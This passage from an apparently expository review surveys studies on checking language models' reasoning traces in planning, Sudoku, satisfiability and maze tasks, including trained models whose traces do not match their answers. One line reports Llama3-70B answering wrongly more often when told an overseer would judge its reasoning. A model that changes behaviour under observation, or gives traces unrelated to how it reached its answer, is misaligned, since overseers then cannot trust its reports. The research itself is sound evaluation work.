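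They then had the models predict eight moves ahead wherever the votes disagreed, and combined predictions from neighboring positions. With these changes, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers of each color and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. The models of early 2025 had failed at 24 moves. The results aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 models had to find the strategy themselves and write the whole solution in one reply. But the new results are evidence against treating the 2025 collapse points as fundamental limits.

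In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, using single replies. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth difficulty level of the Tower of Hanoi. In river crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable at every level, while the other models often failed from the second level on. GPT-5 Pro got furthest in checker jumping.

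The checker-jumping results need some caution because the published validator would accept some illegal moves. The rules allow jumps only over a checker of the other color, but the validator tests only that the jumped cell isn't empty. The study also evaluated final answers rather than traces, so it doesn't show whether Apple's findings about where correct solutions appear in a trace hold for newer models.

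Models still fail when they have room to write out the full solution. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) excluded every puzzle whose shortest solution would not fit into a model's output, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still averaged only 56.21% on the hardest set, which includes the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and satisfiability problems. Two of the Apple paper's findings still hold. Models often make an illegal move early in a solution they have ample room to finish, and their accuracy can drop sharply as a puzzle grows. The size at which it drops depends on the model, the prompt and the puzzle. All of these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026.

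### Testing what agents claim

An agent is a model that acts on an environment through tools. As it works, it makes claims, such as that it has reached the goal or that no plan exists. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) checks such claims without relying on anything the agent wrote to support them. The researchers specified 50 tasks in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and gave the models only a plain-English description. The tasks involve stacking blocks, moving balls with a robot, delivering packages, assigning traffic to servers and placing hospital patients. Ten of the 50 have no solution.

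In the offline version, the model returns a complete plan or declares the task unsolvable. In the online version, it carries out one action at a time and can inspect the current state at any time, but an action whose preconditions don't hold ends the episode. If the model submits the task as finished, the program compares the actual state with the goal. If the model submits it as unsolvable, the program looks up whether that is true. The model's rationale doesn't affect the score, so the test measures whether its claims are correct but not why it made them.

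| | Best result on solvable tasks | Unsolvable tasks recognized, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Offline (1,200 episodes) | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 22 of 240 episodes |
| Online (600 episodes) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 10 of 120 episodes |

The models recognized an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 episodes, or 8.9%, and wrongly called a solvable task unsolvable once in 1,440 episodes. Their claims that no plan existed were therefore rare but almost always correct (32 of 33). More than half of the correct offline claims came from a single task, in which the robot had no gripper that could pick anything up.

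The online environment can't explain the drop from 77.5% to 40%, because an agent could have read the whole description, made a plan and carried it out within the limit on tool calls. But the agents inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and impossible actions ended about two-thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks. A success rate alone would not have shown this, because it doesn't distinguish a plan with an impossible step from one that runs to the end but misses the goal.

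The models tested were already old at the time. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini dated from the summer of 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite came out in early 2025. The study deliberately excluded reasoning models because the prompting methods it tested were designed for models without long traces. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current agents. However, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, recognized only 27% of unsolvable blocks-world tasks.

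GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks offline when it wrote out its reasoning first, compared with 57.5% when it answered directly. It solved nine tasks only when it wrote out its reasoning, and one only when it answered directly. This suggests that the plan depended on the written trace in some way, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and it doesn't show which sentences mattered.

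### Finding the first failure in a long trace

Replaying a plan shows which action failed, but the mistake behind it may lie thousands of words earlier in the trace. ARBOR, the system from Li and colleagues, is designed to find that mistake. A language model first translates each step of the trace into one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, verifying something or ruling it out. A conventional program then arranges the steps in a tree, where each node holds the puzzle's state at that point and each hypothesis opens a new branch.

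For every node, the program can compute whether a new step follows from the state and whether a correct solution is still reachable. In planning tasks, it does the second by running a planner from that node. The Apple simulators lacked this second check in the checker-jumping example, where a legal move had already made the puzzle unsolvable.

The tree records which earlier result each step builds on, so an auditor can start at the final answer and follow its path back to the first unsupported step. This helps in long traces, where many errors sit in branches that the model later abandons. In traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, unsupported steps lay on the path to most wrong answers but few correct ones. A trace with such a step had 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer as a trace of the same length on the same task without one.

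The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of the unsupported derivations across logic grid puzzles, the 24 Game and a set of planning tasks called PlanBench. The planning traces were mostly a single chain of actions with few branches, and impossible actions passed the model's verification and ended up in the plan. Between a sixth and a third of failing traces contained a complete correct solution, but the model moved on and either gave a wrong answer or ran out of tokens.

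Four human experts confirmed 78% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as unsupported, compared with 9% of those flagged by a process reward model, a language model trained to score individual steps. But finding the first failure is harder than flagging errors in general. The translation into operations is at least 89% accurate. At 89%, if mistakes are independent, only about one in ten 20-step stretches would be free of translation errors, and a translation error that comes before the real first failure could be mistaken for it. Li and colleagues tuned the translation to the Qwen3 family, so an auditor would have to revalidate it for other models.

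ARBOR's labels are not ground truth about why a model reasons as it does. The tree shows how the written steps depend on each other, but not whether the model relied on them.

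## Checking deductions in Sudoku and satisfiability problems

A plan is correct if it reaches the goal, whatever the model's reasons for choosing its moves. In Sudoku and satisfiability problems, the steps are deductions, so an auditor also needs to check whether each conclusion follows from what came before. In several studies since 2025, models often gave correct answers without arguments that supported them.

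### Explanations of 6×6 Sudoku

*Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* (Maiya, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that can solve a Sudoku can also explain the solution. The puzzles were 6×6 grids with 2×3 boxes and the digits 1 to 6, and a solver confirmed that each had exactly one solution. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 59 of 100 puzzles, while four open-weight models solved none.

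The researchers then collected o1-preview's explanations for 20 puzzles of varying difficulty, of which it had solved 13 (65%). Two raters from a pool of three experts judged each explanation, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to three questions. That gave 40 ratings per question.

| Question | Yes | Maybe | No | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it justify the solution? | 2 | 21 | 17 | 0.6 |
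| Is it clear and detailed? | 3 | 13 | 24 | 0.4 |
| Does it teach solving strategies? | 1 | 21 | 18 | 0.6 |

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, so these raters agreed moderately well. Only 5% of their ratings accepted the explanation as a justification. They found that o1-preview often placed the right digit but rarely gave a reason for it, and that it misused basic Sudoku terms.

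Seven of the 20 solutions were wrong, and no explanation can justify a wrong grid. But those seven account for only 14 of the 40 ratings. At most two of the 26 ratings for correct solutions were "yes".

The raters saw only the explanations o1-preview wrote for the user, because OpenAI hides the model's reasoning trace. The model may have worked out reasons in the trace that it left out of the explanations. The raters also judged each explanation as a whole, so the results don't show how many individual steps were unsupported. o1-preview dates from September 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

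*Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (2025) separated explaining from solving. In Hitori, the player shades cells so that no unshaded number repeats in a row or column. The researchers gave a language model a solver's proof of a single step and asked it to put the proof into words. Two experts rated each of 275 explanations. The model was often imprecise about trivial steps, even though it had been given the correct reason. Its explanations improved slightly when the prompt contained only the cells relevant to the step. Poor explanations can therefore come from the wording as well as from the deduction, though the model hadn't found these proofs itself.

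### Deduction and guessing on larger grids

In *Sudoku-Bench*, Seely, Imajuku and colleagues (2025) looked at how models start a hard puzzle. Their 100 puzzles were mostly Sudoku variants with extra rules, such as digits that must add up along an arrow. Many begin with an almost empty grid, and the solver must find a "break-in", a deduction that combines several rules to fix the first digits. An expert found the break-in for one puzzle after about four and a half minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the rules of the same puzzle but, according to the summary of its reasoning, soon turned to guessing and search.

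In one version of the test, the model had to place at least one digit per turn, and a wrong digit ended the attempt. On 9×9 grids, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed an average of 1.8 correct digits before it failed or stopped. The program compared each digit with the unique solution, so a lucky guess would pass.

Models also had trouble recovering from mistakes. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025), reasoning models applied Sudoku strategies more systematically than ordinary models but did not revise wrong inferences. This observation comes from only ten puzzles, and the models solved none of them. Srivastava and colleagues describe a similar problem in Qwen3-4B, a small model. The version that wrote a long trace filled in 64% of the cells correctly, compared with 27% for the other version, but its reasoning broke down when it had to backtrack.

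By 2026 the best models were solving some full-size Sudokus. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15, but the benchmark's program did not check its reasons. Berdoz and colleagues examined the written reasoning of open-weight models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle. They linked each claim in a trace to the claims it was based on and measured how much the reasoning concentrated on a few lines of argument. More concentrated traces contained a larger share of correct claims, and their first error came deeper in the chain of inferences. In longer traces, a larger share of the claims were for verification. A program checked the claims, but a language model assigned the links between them, so the evidence that a claim was correct is stronger than the evidence that it followed from the claims before it.

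### Why the two verdicts in satisfiability differ

A model can show that a formula is satisfiable by giving one assignment that satisfies it, which a program can check by going through the clauses once. To show that a formula is unsatisfiable, the model has to rule out every assignment, and there are 1,024 of them with 10 variables and about 69 billion with 36.

A proof that a formula is unsatisfiable doesn't have to list every assignment, because a single contradiction can rule out many. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives an example with four clauses: (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y) and (not x or not y). Suppose x is false. The first clause then requires y to be true, and the second requires it to be false. If x is true, the third clause requires y to be true, and the fourth requires it to be false. Both cases fail, so the formula has no solution. A model that checked only one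 case and answered "unsatisfiable" would be correct but would not have proved it.

There are only two possible verdicts, satisfiable or unsatisfiable, so a guess is often right. For satisfiable formulas, an auditor can also demand the satisfying assignment, which is much harder to guess. A random assignment satisfies a three-variable clause seven times in eight, so it satisfies 43 random clauses only about once in 300 tries. Unsatisfiable formulas have no equally simple check. Most studies compare the model's verdict with a solver's and either leave the argument unchecked or have a language model judge it.

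### DeepSeek-R1 near the phase transition

In a 3-SAT problem, every clause has three alternatives. Random formulas with few clauses per variable almost always have a solution, and those with many almost never do. For large formulas, the change is abrupt and comes at about 4.267 clauses per variable, where half the formulas are satisfiable. Researchers call it a phase transition, by analogy with freezing water. Solvers take longest near this point because simple rules of thumb no longer settle the question, so the solvers have to search.

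*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) used the transition to separate reasoning from shortcuts. A model can often guess whether a formula is satisfiable from its number of clauses, but this cue is nearly useless close to the transition. The study gave five models about 5,000 formulas with at most 10 variables and asked for a satisfying assignment if one existed. Near the transition, accuracy fell to about 10% for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 also did worse there, but its accuracy was still higher than the other models' accuracy on easy formulas.

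R1's traces look like a record of search, but in one annotated trace it declared a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable after mistakes that a checker could have caught. It had set x10 to false, which satisfied the clause "not x10, or x5, or x4". When it later set x4 to false, it wrote that this clause required x5 to be true. That is a unit-propagation mistake, since a satisfied clause forces nothing. R1 also backtracked past the point where it had set x3 to true but kept using that value, and so derived a value for x2 that nothing required.

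R1 also left branches of its search unexplored, then wrote that every path it had tried led to a contradiction and that the formula might therefore be unsatisfiable. This conclusion wouldn't have followed even if each deduction had been correct. A checker that tests steps one at a time would miss this gap, so it also has to confirm that the branches cover every case.

Hazra and colleagues conclude that R1 has, to some extent, learned the logic of search. R1's accuracy barely depended on how many assignments satisfied a formula, whereas the other models did better when there were more solutions to find. The wording of the traces is weaker evidence, since a model could imitate the style of a search without doing one. But near the transition, R1 often correctly judged a formula satisfiable without finding a satisfying assignment, which left its verdict unsupported.

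R1's search was also less orderly when the researchers presented the same kind of problem as a restaurant menu with diners' likes and dislikes. In one such trace, it made the opposite error and called an unsatisfiable problem satisfiable.

### Correct verdicts with faulty traces

In *SATBench*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often a correct verdict comes with a faulty trace. They turned formulas into 2,100 short stories, for example about which musicians perform in which genres, and asked models whether all the conditions in a story could hold at once. When a model's verdict was right, GPT-4o judged the trace behind it.

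GPT-4o acted as the judge. For a satisfiable puzzle, it extracted the model's assignment and tested it against each clause. For an unsatisfiable one, it compared the model's argument with an unsatisfiable core, a small set of clauses that cannot all be true together, which a solver had found beforehand.

The published trace scores appear to count every puzzle, including those with a wrong verdict. Dividing them by the verdict scores gives the share of correct verdicts whose trace GPT-4o rejected.

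| Model | Correct "satisfiable" verdicts with a rejected trace | Correct "unsatisfiable" verdicts with a rejected trace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B | 33% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 16% |
| o4-mini | 23% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 9% |

Based on GPT-4o's reading of the traces, between a sixth and almost half of the correct verdicts on satisfiable puzzles lacked a working assignment. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to answer "satisfiable" without checking.

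The lower rates for unsatisfiable puzzles don't necessarily mean that the arguments were better, because the standard was looser. An assignment fails if it violates one clause, but GPT-4o could accept an argument that "meaningfully reflects" the known cause even if the argument missed a case. A judge may also reject a sound argument, since a formula can contain several independent contradictions and the solver's core shows only one.

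In a human check of 100 examples, GPT-4o judged traces correctly 93% of the time. An error rate of 7% is too small to explain Claude's 44%, but it is close to the 8% and 9% in the other column. GPT-4o's most common error was extracting only part of an assignment and rejecting a sound trace, which would make models look worse on satisfiable puzzles. Some of this uncertainty was avoidable, because although a language model may have to extract the assignment from the prose, a program could then test it against the clauses without error.

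On the hardest puzzles, with 31 to 50 clauses, GPT-4o strongly favored the answer "satisfiable". It correctly judged 81.1% of the satisfiable puzzles but only 18.9% of the unsatisfiable ones. A program that ignored the puzzle and answered "satisfiable" 81.1% of the time would get the same scores. R1, by contrast, did better on the unsatisfiable puzzles, with 83.6% correct, compared with 71.4% of the satisfiable ones.

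### Pairs of nearly identical formulas

A test can expose this kind of bias by pairing each unsatisfiable formula with a nearly identical satisfiable one. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, made such pairs by changing one alternative in a clause or deleting a clause, and used a solver to confirm that each edit changed whether the formula was satisfiable. The two formulas have nearly the same length and the same variables, so a model can't use superficial cues to tell them apart.

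Zhang and colleagues' accurate differentiation rate is the share of pairs in which a model gets both verdicts right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 50% but a differentiation rate of zero. Coin flips would get both right in 25% of pairs, and random answers that were "satisfiable" 81.1% of the time would do so in about 15%.

With 25 or more variables, models that don't write long traces typically scored below 20%, while their ordinary accuracy stayed near 50%. They scored lower than coin flips would because they favored one answer. GPT-5 scored 79% with 25 variables and 35% with 50, but about four-fifths of the 50-variable runs timed out, and the 35% covers only those that finished. On 2-SAT, where each clause has two alternatives and a fast algorithm exists, GPT-5's score stayed high up to 50 variables.

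The researchers also translated the formulas into vertex cover, a puzzle about choosing a limited number of points in a network so that every line touches at least one of them. With 25 variables, GPT-5's score fell from 79% on the formulas to about 27% on vertex cover, although the logical question was the same. The network has many more parts than the formula, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, a model that scores well on formulas may not handle the same constraints in another form.

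Zhang and colleagues also asked each model how many times it had branched and backtracked. A conventional solver branches most near the phase transition, but the models' reported counts showed no such peak, and the researchers concluded that the counts don't reflect a solver-like search. A model might search differently from a solver and report that correctly, so this result doesn't directly test whether the reports were accurate. A fairer test would compare the reported counts with the branches in the model's own trace.

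### Looking for an assignment that doesn't exist

Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, studied the reasoning traces models write when they get an unsatisfiable formula wrong. They tested five open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. A pattern-matching program labeled each sentence by its function, such as assigning a value, checking a clause or looking for a contradiction, but didn't judge whether the sentence was true.

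The Qwen models solved nearly all the unsatisfiable formulas. On these formulas, Llama3-70B falsely answered "satisfiable" in 80% of its completed attempts, and its accuracy was 15.9%, compared with 52.6% on satisfiable formulas of suitable difficulty. In the failed traces, models repeatedly proposed and checked assignments and did less to derive contradictions, although they needed to prove that no satisfying assignment exists. Llama3-70B falsely answered "satisfiable" more often when the prompt included a notice that an overseer would check whether its reasoning looked careful.

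The researchers then tested whether these patterns could separate failed traces from successful ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed trace gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Whole trace, without answer-related features | Only the sentences before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.800 | 0.507 |
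| Llama3-70B | 0.795 | 0.570 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.905 | 0.569 |

The gap probably arises because a completed trace on an unsatisfiable formula is wrong exactly when it concludes "satisfiable", so any sign of the conclusion also predicts the error. Sourav and Balwani removed the features that describe the answer directly, but the proportions and order of the remaining sentence types are still measured over the whole trace. A trace that ends in "satisfiable" tends to finish by checking an assignment, while one that ends in "unsatisfiable" tends to finish by setting out contradictions. Before reaching a conclusion, both kinds of trace consist largely of trying values and checking clauses, so they are hard to tell apart. The high scores therefore help describe a failure after the trace is complete but wouldn't let anyone stop it in progress.

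Wrong traces came with more warning when the formulas were satisfiable. A detector flagged 80.2% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the answer, and half of those warnings came at least 23 sentences ahead. For Llama3-70B it flagged only 35.7%. The researchers don't report how many correct traces it flagged, so it isn't clear how useful the warnings would be.

In a further test, Llama3-70B retried 52 of the unsatisfiable formulas it had wrongly called satisfiable. A general request to be careful corrected 6 of these verdicts. A prompt telling it to split the problem into cases, follow the consequences and look for contradictions corrected 44. This suggests that the model could often reach the right verdict once it had a suitable procedure.

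But the successful prompt also told the model that the formula might be unsatisfiable and to try to prove it. Every formula in this experiment was unsatisfiable, so part of the gain may have come from the hint. Running the same prompt on satisfiable formulas, ideally in matched pairs, would show whether it improved the reasoning or just made the model more likely to answer "unsatisfiable". The researchers also scored only the verdict, so some of the 44 corrected answers may rest on incomplete arguments.

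### Proofs that a program can check

Solvers can already make an "unsatisfiable" verdict checkable. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes a format in which each step adds a clause and lists the earlier clauses that justify it, in the order the checker should apply them. In the four-clause example, the first step adds "x" and cites clauses 1 and 2. The second step cites that new clause and clauses 3 and 4 to derive a contradiction. The checker follows these references without searching or interpreting prose.

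*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) applies the same principle to language-model agents on 2-SAT. An agent has to supply a full assignment if it answers "satisfiable", or two chains of implications if it answers "unsatisfiable", one from some variable being true to its being false and the other back. For the four-clause formula, one chain goes from x being true to y being true to x being false, and the other goes from x being false to y being true to x being true. The program checks that each link comes from a clause.

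Every unsatisfiable 2-SAT formula has a pair of implication chains, one leading from a variable to its negation and the other leading back, and a program can find such a pair quickly. A valid pair proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, though a model that provides one might still have settled on its verdict first and built the chains afterwards. Proofs of unsatisfiability for 3-SAT can become extremely long, so a model may run out of room to write one even when its verdict is correct.

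## Training models on correct and mismatched search traces

Outsiders don't know exactly what a large commercial model was trained on, so a faulty step in its trace can have many origins. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by training a small model from scratch on traces they generated themselves. They can also train a second model on deliberately spoiled traces and compare the two. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues did both with mazes in *Beyond Semantics* (2026, first posted in May 2025). They concluded that traces can raise accuracy even if their content has nothing to do with the problem. Their data support that conclusion for small models, but not the broader one that traces and answers are only loosely related.

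### A* and Searchformer

A* is a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. It keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It scores each cell by the number of steps taken from the start plus an estimate of the steps left. In these mazes, the estimate is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest score, moves it to the closed list, and puts its free neighbors on the open list. When it moves the goal to the closed list, it follows the path back to the start.

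Suppose a 3×3 grid has columns and rows numbered from 0. The start is at column 0, row 0, the goal is at column 2, row 0, and the cell between them is a wall. The search begins as follows, where "create" means adding a cell to the open list and "close" means moving it to the closed list.

| Operation | Steps so far + estimate | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| create 0 0 | 0 + 2 | The start |
| close 0 0 | 0 + 2 | Its neighbor to the right is a wall |
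| create 0 1 | 1 + 3 | The only free neighbor |
| close 0 1 | 1 + 3 | |
| create 0 2 | 2 + 4 | Leads away from the goal |
| create 1 1 | 2 + 2 | |
| close 1 1 | 2 + 2 | Its total is 4, and the other open cell's is 6 |

*Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of training on such logs. The researchers trained some Transformers to write the log of A*'s operations and then the path, and others to write only the path. The path-only models did much worse with 100,000 training examples or fewer, but with enough data they caught up with the weakest of the models that wrote logs. On more than 90% of the test mazes, the log-writing models reproduced A*'s log and path, often thousands of tokens long, without one wrong token.

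The team then tried to shorten the traces for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. A model wrote 32 solutions to each training puzzle, and the researchers retrained it on the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan. After three rounds, the model, which they called Searchformer, solved 93.7% of the test puzzles optimally, up from 90.8%. Its traces for those puzzles were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s. The researchers selected solutions only by plan and length, so the shorter traces didn't have to obey A*'s rules.

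### Replaying the two lists

Valmeekam and colleagues used the same trace format on 30×30 mazes. Their models have about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they started from random weights, so everything they learned about mazes came from the training examples. One model was trained on mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two free cells. Another was trained on Searchformer-style mazes, where 30–50% of the cells are walls placed at random. The researchers then tested both models on 1,000 mazes of each of five types. An answer is correct if the path reaches the goal through free cells.

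The checker replays the trace, updates the open and closed lists after each operation, and records the first error. The results below cover all 5,000 test mazes.

| First error | Wilson-trained model | Searchformer-style model |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the trace can't be parsed | 35.8% | 31.1% |
| Closes a cell that isn't on the open list | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| Final path doesn't match the search | 8.2% | 6.7% |
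| Explores a wall | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Never closes the goal | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Closes a cell twice | Under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Opens a cell that isn't a neighbor | 0% | 0.1% |
| No error | 42.6% | 39.7% |

An earlier version of the paper also listed an error for closing a cell while another open cell had a lower total, such as closing "0 2" before "1 1" in the small example. The later breakdown does not include this category.

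In some cases the search obeys the rules, but the model then gives a different path from the one the search found. These mismatches bear most directly on whether the model relies on its trace, because at least part of the answer must have come from something other than a correct reading of it.

### Valid traces among right and wrong answers

When the Wilson-trained model solved a Wilson maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. The figure for the Searchformer-style model on its own type of maze was 81.1% overall and 51.8% on the longest problems. So a right answer doesn't guarantee a valid trace, even for a model trained only on valid traces.

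However, all-or-nothing scoring is strict for traces this long. If each trace has 1,000 operations, an average of one error per 1,500 operations would make about half of all traces invalid. Many errors are also harmless. A model that wrongly opens a wall cell in a far corner has broken A*'s rules, but it may still have found the path in the rest of the trace. So a right answer after an invalid trace doesn't show that the model found the answer without using the trace.

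Valmeekam and colleagues describe the link between valid traces and right answers as loose. The percentages above aren't enough to establish that, because they cover only right answers. If 81% of the wrong answers also came with valid traces, there would be no link, and if none did, the link would be strong. The paper's appendix gives accuracy, validity and error rates for the Searchformer-style model, which can be used to calculate approximately how many wrong answers came with valid traces. The exact counts can't be recovered because the published percentages are rounded.

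| | Valid trace | Invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1,933 | 303 |
| Wrong answer | 53 | 2,711 |

About 86% of right answers came with a valid trace, compared with 2% of wrong answers. The correlation between having a valid trace and having a right answer is 0.86. Part of this correlation comes from the checker, which counts a trace as invalid if the final path doesn't match it. But even if all 336 of those mismatches were valid searches followed by wrong answers, only 14% of wrong answers would have a valid trace, and the correlation would be about 0.72. For this model, a valid trace is a good sign that the answer is right.

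This is still not evidence of reliance, because an easy maze could lead to both a valid trace and a right answer without one causing the other.

### Giving each maze another maze's trace

To test whether the content of the traces matters, the researchers kept each maze paired with its correct path but shuffled the traces among the mazes. A model trained on this data learns to write a well-formed search of another maze, with a different start, goal and walls, and then the right path for the maze it is given. None of these models' traces passed the checker.

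The swapped model nevertheless solved 83.3% of Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces. Among models trained on Searchformer-style mazes, the swapped model did better on every type of maze.

| Test mazes | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|
| Searchformer-style (familiar) | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Drunkard's walk (caves carved by a random walk) | 62.1% | 95.4% |
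| Kruskal's algorithm | 44.6% | 51.0% |
| Wilson's algorithm | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Depth-first search | 19.9% | 29.0% |

The larger differences persisted in repeat runs. With new starting weights, the scores on drunkard's-walk mazes were 66.3% and 87.8%, and with a new shuffle of the traces, the swapped model scored 92.5%. But some scores changed by 8 or 9 points between runs, so the 3-point difference on Wilson mazes could easily be due to chance.

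The result also depends on how well the researchers train the comparison model. In an earlier version of the paper, with 500,000 training mazes, the correct-trace model solved only 31.9% of Wilson mazes, while the swapped-trace model solved 70.3%. The correct-trace model did better with a tenth of the data (50.1%), which suggests that the larger training run went badly. The later correct-trace model nearly closed the gap.

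A model trained on paths alone solved only 3.3% of Wilson mazes in that earlier version, so even irrelevant traces seemed to help a lot. On Sokoban, however, the path-only model did best, solving 18.1% of a set of harder puzzles, compared with 2.3% for the swapped model and 1.1% for the correct-trace model. Both trace-trained models solved so few puzzles that the test shows little about the value of correct traces.

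The researchers also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces, with 50,000 Wilson mazes in each mixture. Accuracy was highest when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, and lower in between. The models solved 64.7% of Wilson mazes with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three-quarters. If the traces had no effect on the models' solutions, changing the mixture shouldn't have changed accuracy.

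### Two claims that the swap test can't join

The swap test shows that a model can solve these mazes accurately without writing valid traces, but not that traces never reflect the computation behind an answer. A swapped trace contains no information about the maze, so a model trained on swapped traces has to learn to find the path directly from the maze. The model trained on correct traces is a separate model, and it may well get its path from the search it writes out.

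That would also explain why the correct-trace model often does worse. A model that depends on its search gets the answer wrong when the search breaks down, whereas a model that ignores its trace is unaffected. The checker couldn't parse 35.8% of the traces from the correct-trace model trained on Wilson mazes, compared with 10.1% from its swapped counterpart. The unparseable traces probably include those that hit the length limit before reaching a path, so some of the swapped model's advantage may come from finishing more often. The U-shaped curve fits this account too, since a model trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces can't fully rely on its trace or fully learn to ignore it. These are inferences from the published figures. A direct test would be to alter the correct-trace model's search and check whether its path changes.

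It is harder to explain why irrelevant traces beat no traces. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the extra text works like a helpful addition to the prompt, which needn't mean anything to a person. Alternatively, the extra tokens may help because each one gives the model another pass through its layers, during which it could work on the path internally while writing about some other maze. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which meaningless filler tokens helped with a task whose parts can be solved in parallel, but did not replace a trace for step-by-step computation.

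The benefit could also come from training. A search of the wrong maze still shows which cells are next to each other and how coordinates change from one step to the next. A model with random starting weights has to learn this, and it learns less from a short list of path cells than from a long search. Training a model on filler of the same length would help separate these explanations. If filler worked as well as swapped traces, extra computation would be enough to explain the benefit. If it didn't, the structure of the searches would matter even when they belong to other mazes.

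### Reinforcement learning on answers alone

The researchers then trained the models further with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The model makes 16 attempts at each maze, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that score above the group's average. The reward depends only on the final path. Developers train reasoning models in a similar way, but here researchers can use a checker to track what happens to the traces.

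The Searchformer-style model's accuracy on its own type of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, matching the swapped model's score before any reinforcement learning. The share of its right answers that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Trace validity rose slightly for the Wilson-trained model.

A drop in validity, the percentage of right answers that have a valid trace, can be misleading because the model now solves mazes it used to fail. Multiplying accuracy by validity gives the share of all mazes with both a right answer and a valid trace. The last three rows show the models trained on mixtures, tested on Wilson mazes.

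| Model | Accuracy | Validity among right answers | Right and valid, of all mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchformer-style | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% | 46% → 39% |
| A quarter swapped | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% | 55% → 76% |
| Half swapped | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% | 50% → 65% |
| Three-quarters swapped | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% | 18% → 12% |

In the half-swapped model, valid traces with right answers became more common, even though they made up a smaller share of all right answers. In the Searchformer-style model, they became rarer, so new solutions with invalid traces don't explain the whole decline in that share. Over all five maze types, the share of this model's traces without any error also fell, rising from 39.7% to 41.8% halfway through training and then dropping to 32.8%. Traces that couldn't be parsed became less common, but the share that first failed by closing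 a cell not on the open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%.

That error may mean that the model wandered through cells it had no reason to visit, or that it left out some of the "create" lines but kept searching sensibly. A checker built for A* rejects both kinds of trace. Searchformer's shortened traces show that a model can depart from A*'s log and still solve puzzles well, so a fall in validity doesn't by itself show that the traces became useless.

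Still, rewarding correct answers clearly affected traces differently across models. It made them more valid in models that mostly wrote valid traces for Wilson mazes, and less valid in the model that had learned mainly from swapped traces. One would expect this if the training strengthens whatever already leads to right answers. The Searchformer-style model doesn't fit the pattern, since it had never seen a swapped trace.

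Studies of pretrained language models also find that the effect varies. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, rewarding only its answers. They cut its traces off at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. By this measure, the trace became less important to the answer in 19 of the tasks. On tasks where the trace ended up mattering little, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so those tasks apparently didn't require a written trace. Briefly training the model on good traces first made its later traces matter more, as did adding a reward for traces that affected the answer.

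Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* that reinforcement learning on answers to school arithmetic problems made traces more coherent from one step to the next, especially on problems the model had newly learned to solve. They used a language model to find the errors, and they warn that a locally coherent trace isn't necessarily valid. Developers can also reward the steps themselves if a program can check them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on checkable logical steps in *VeriLogic* and report average gains of 5.00% and 6.39% over strong baselines for two model families. These gains are in accuracy and don't show whether the models rely more on the steps they write.

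### Trace length and the difficulty of a maze

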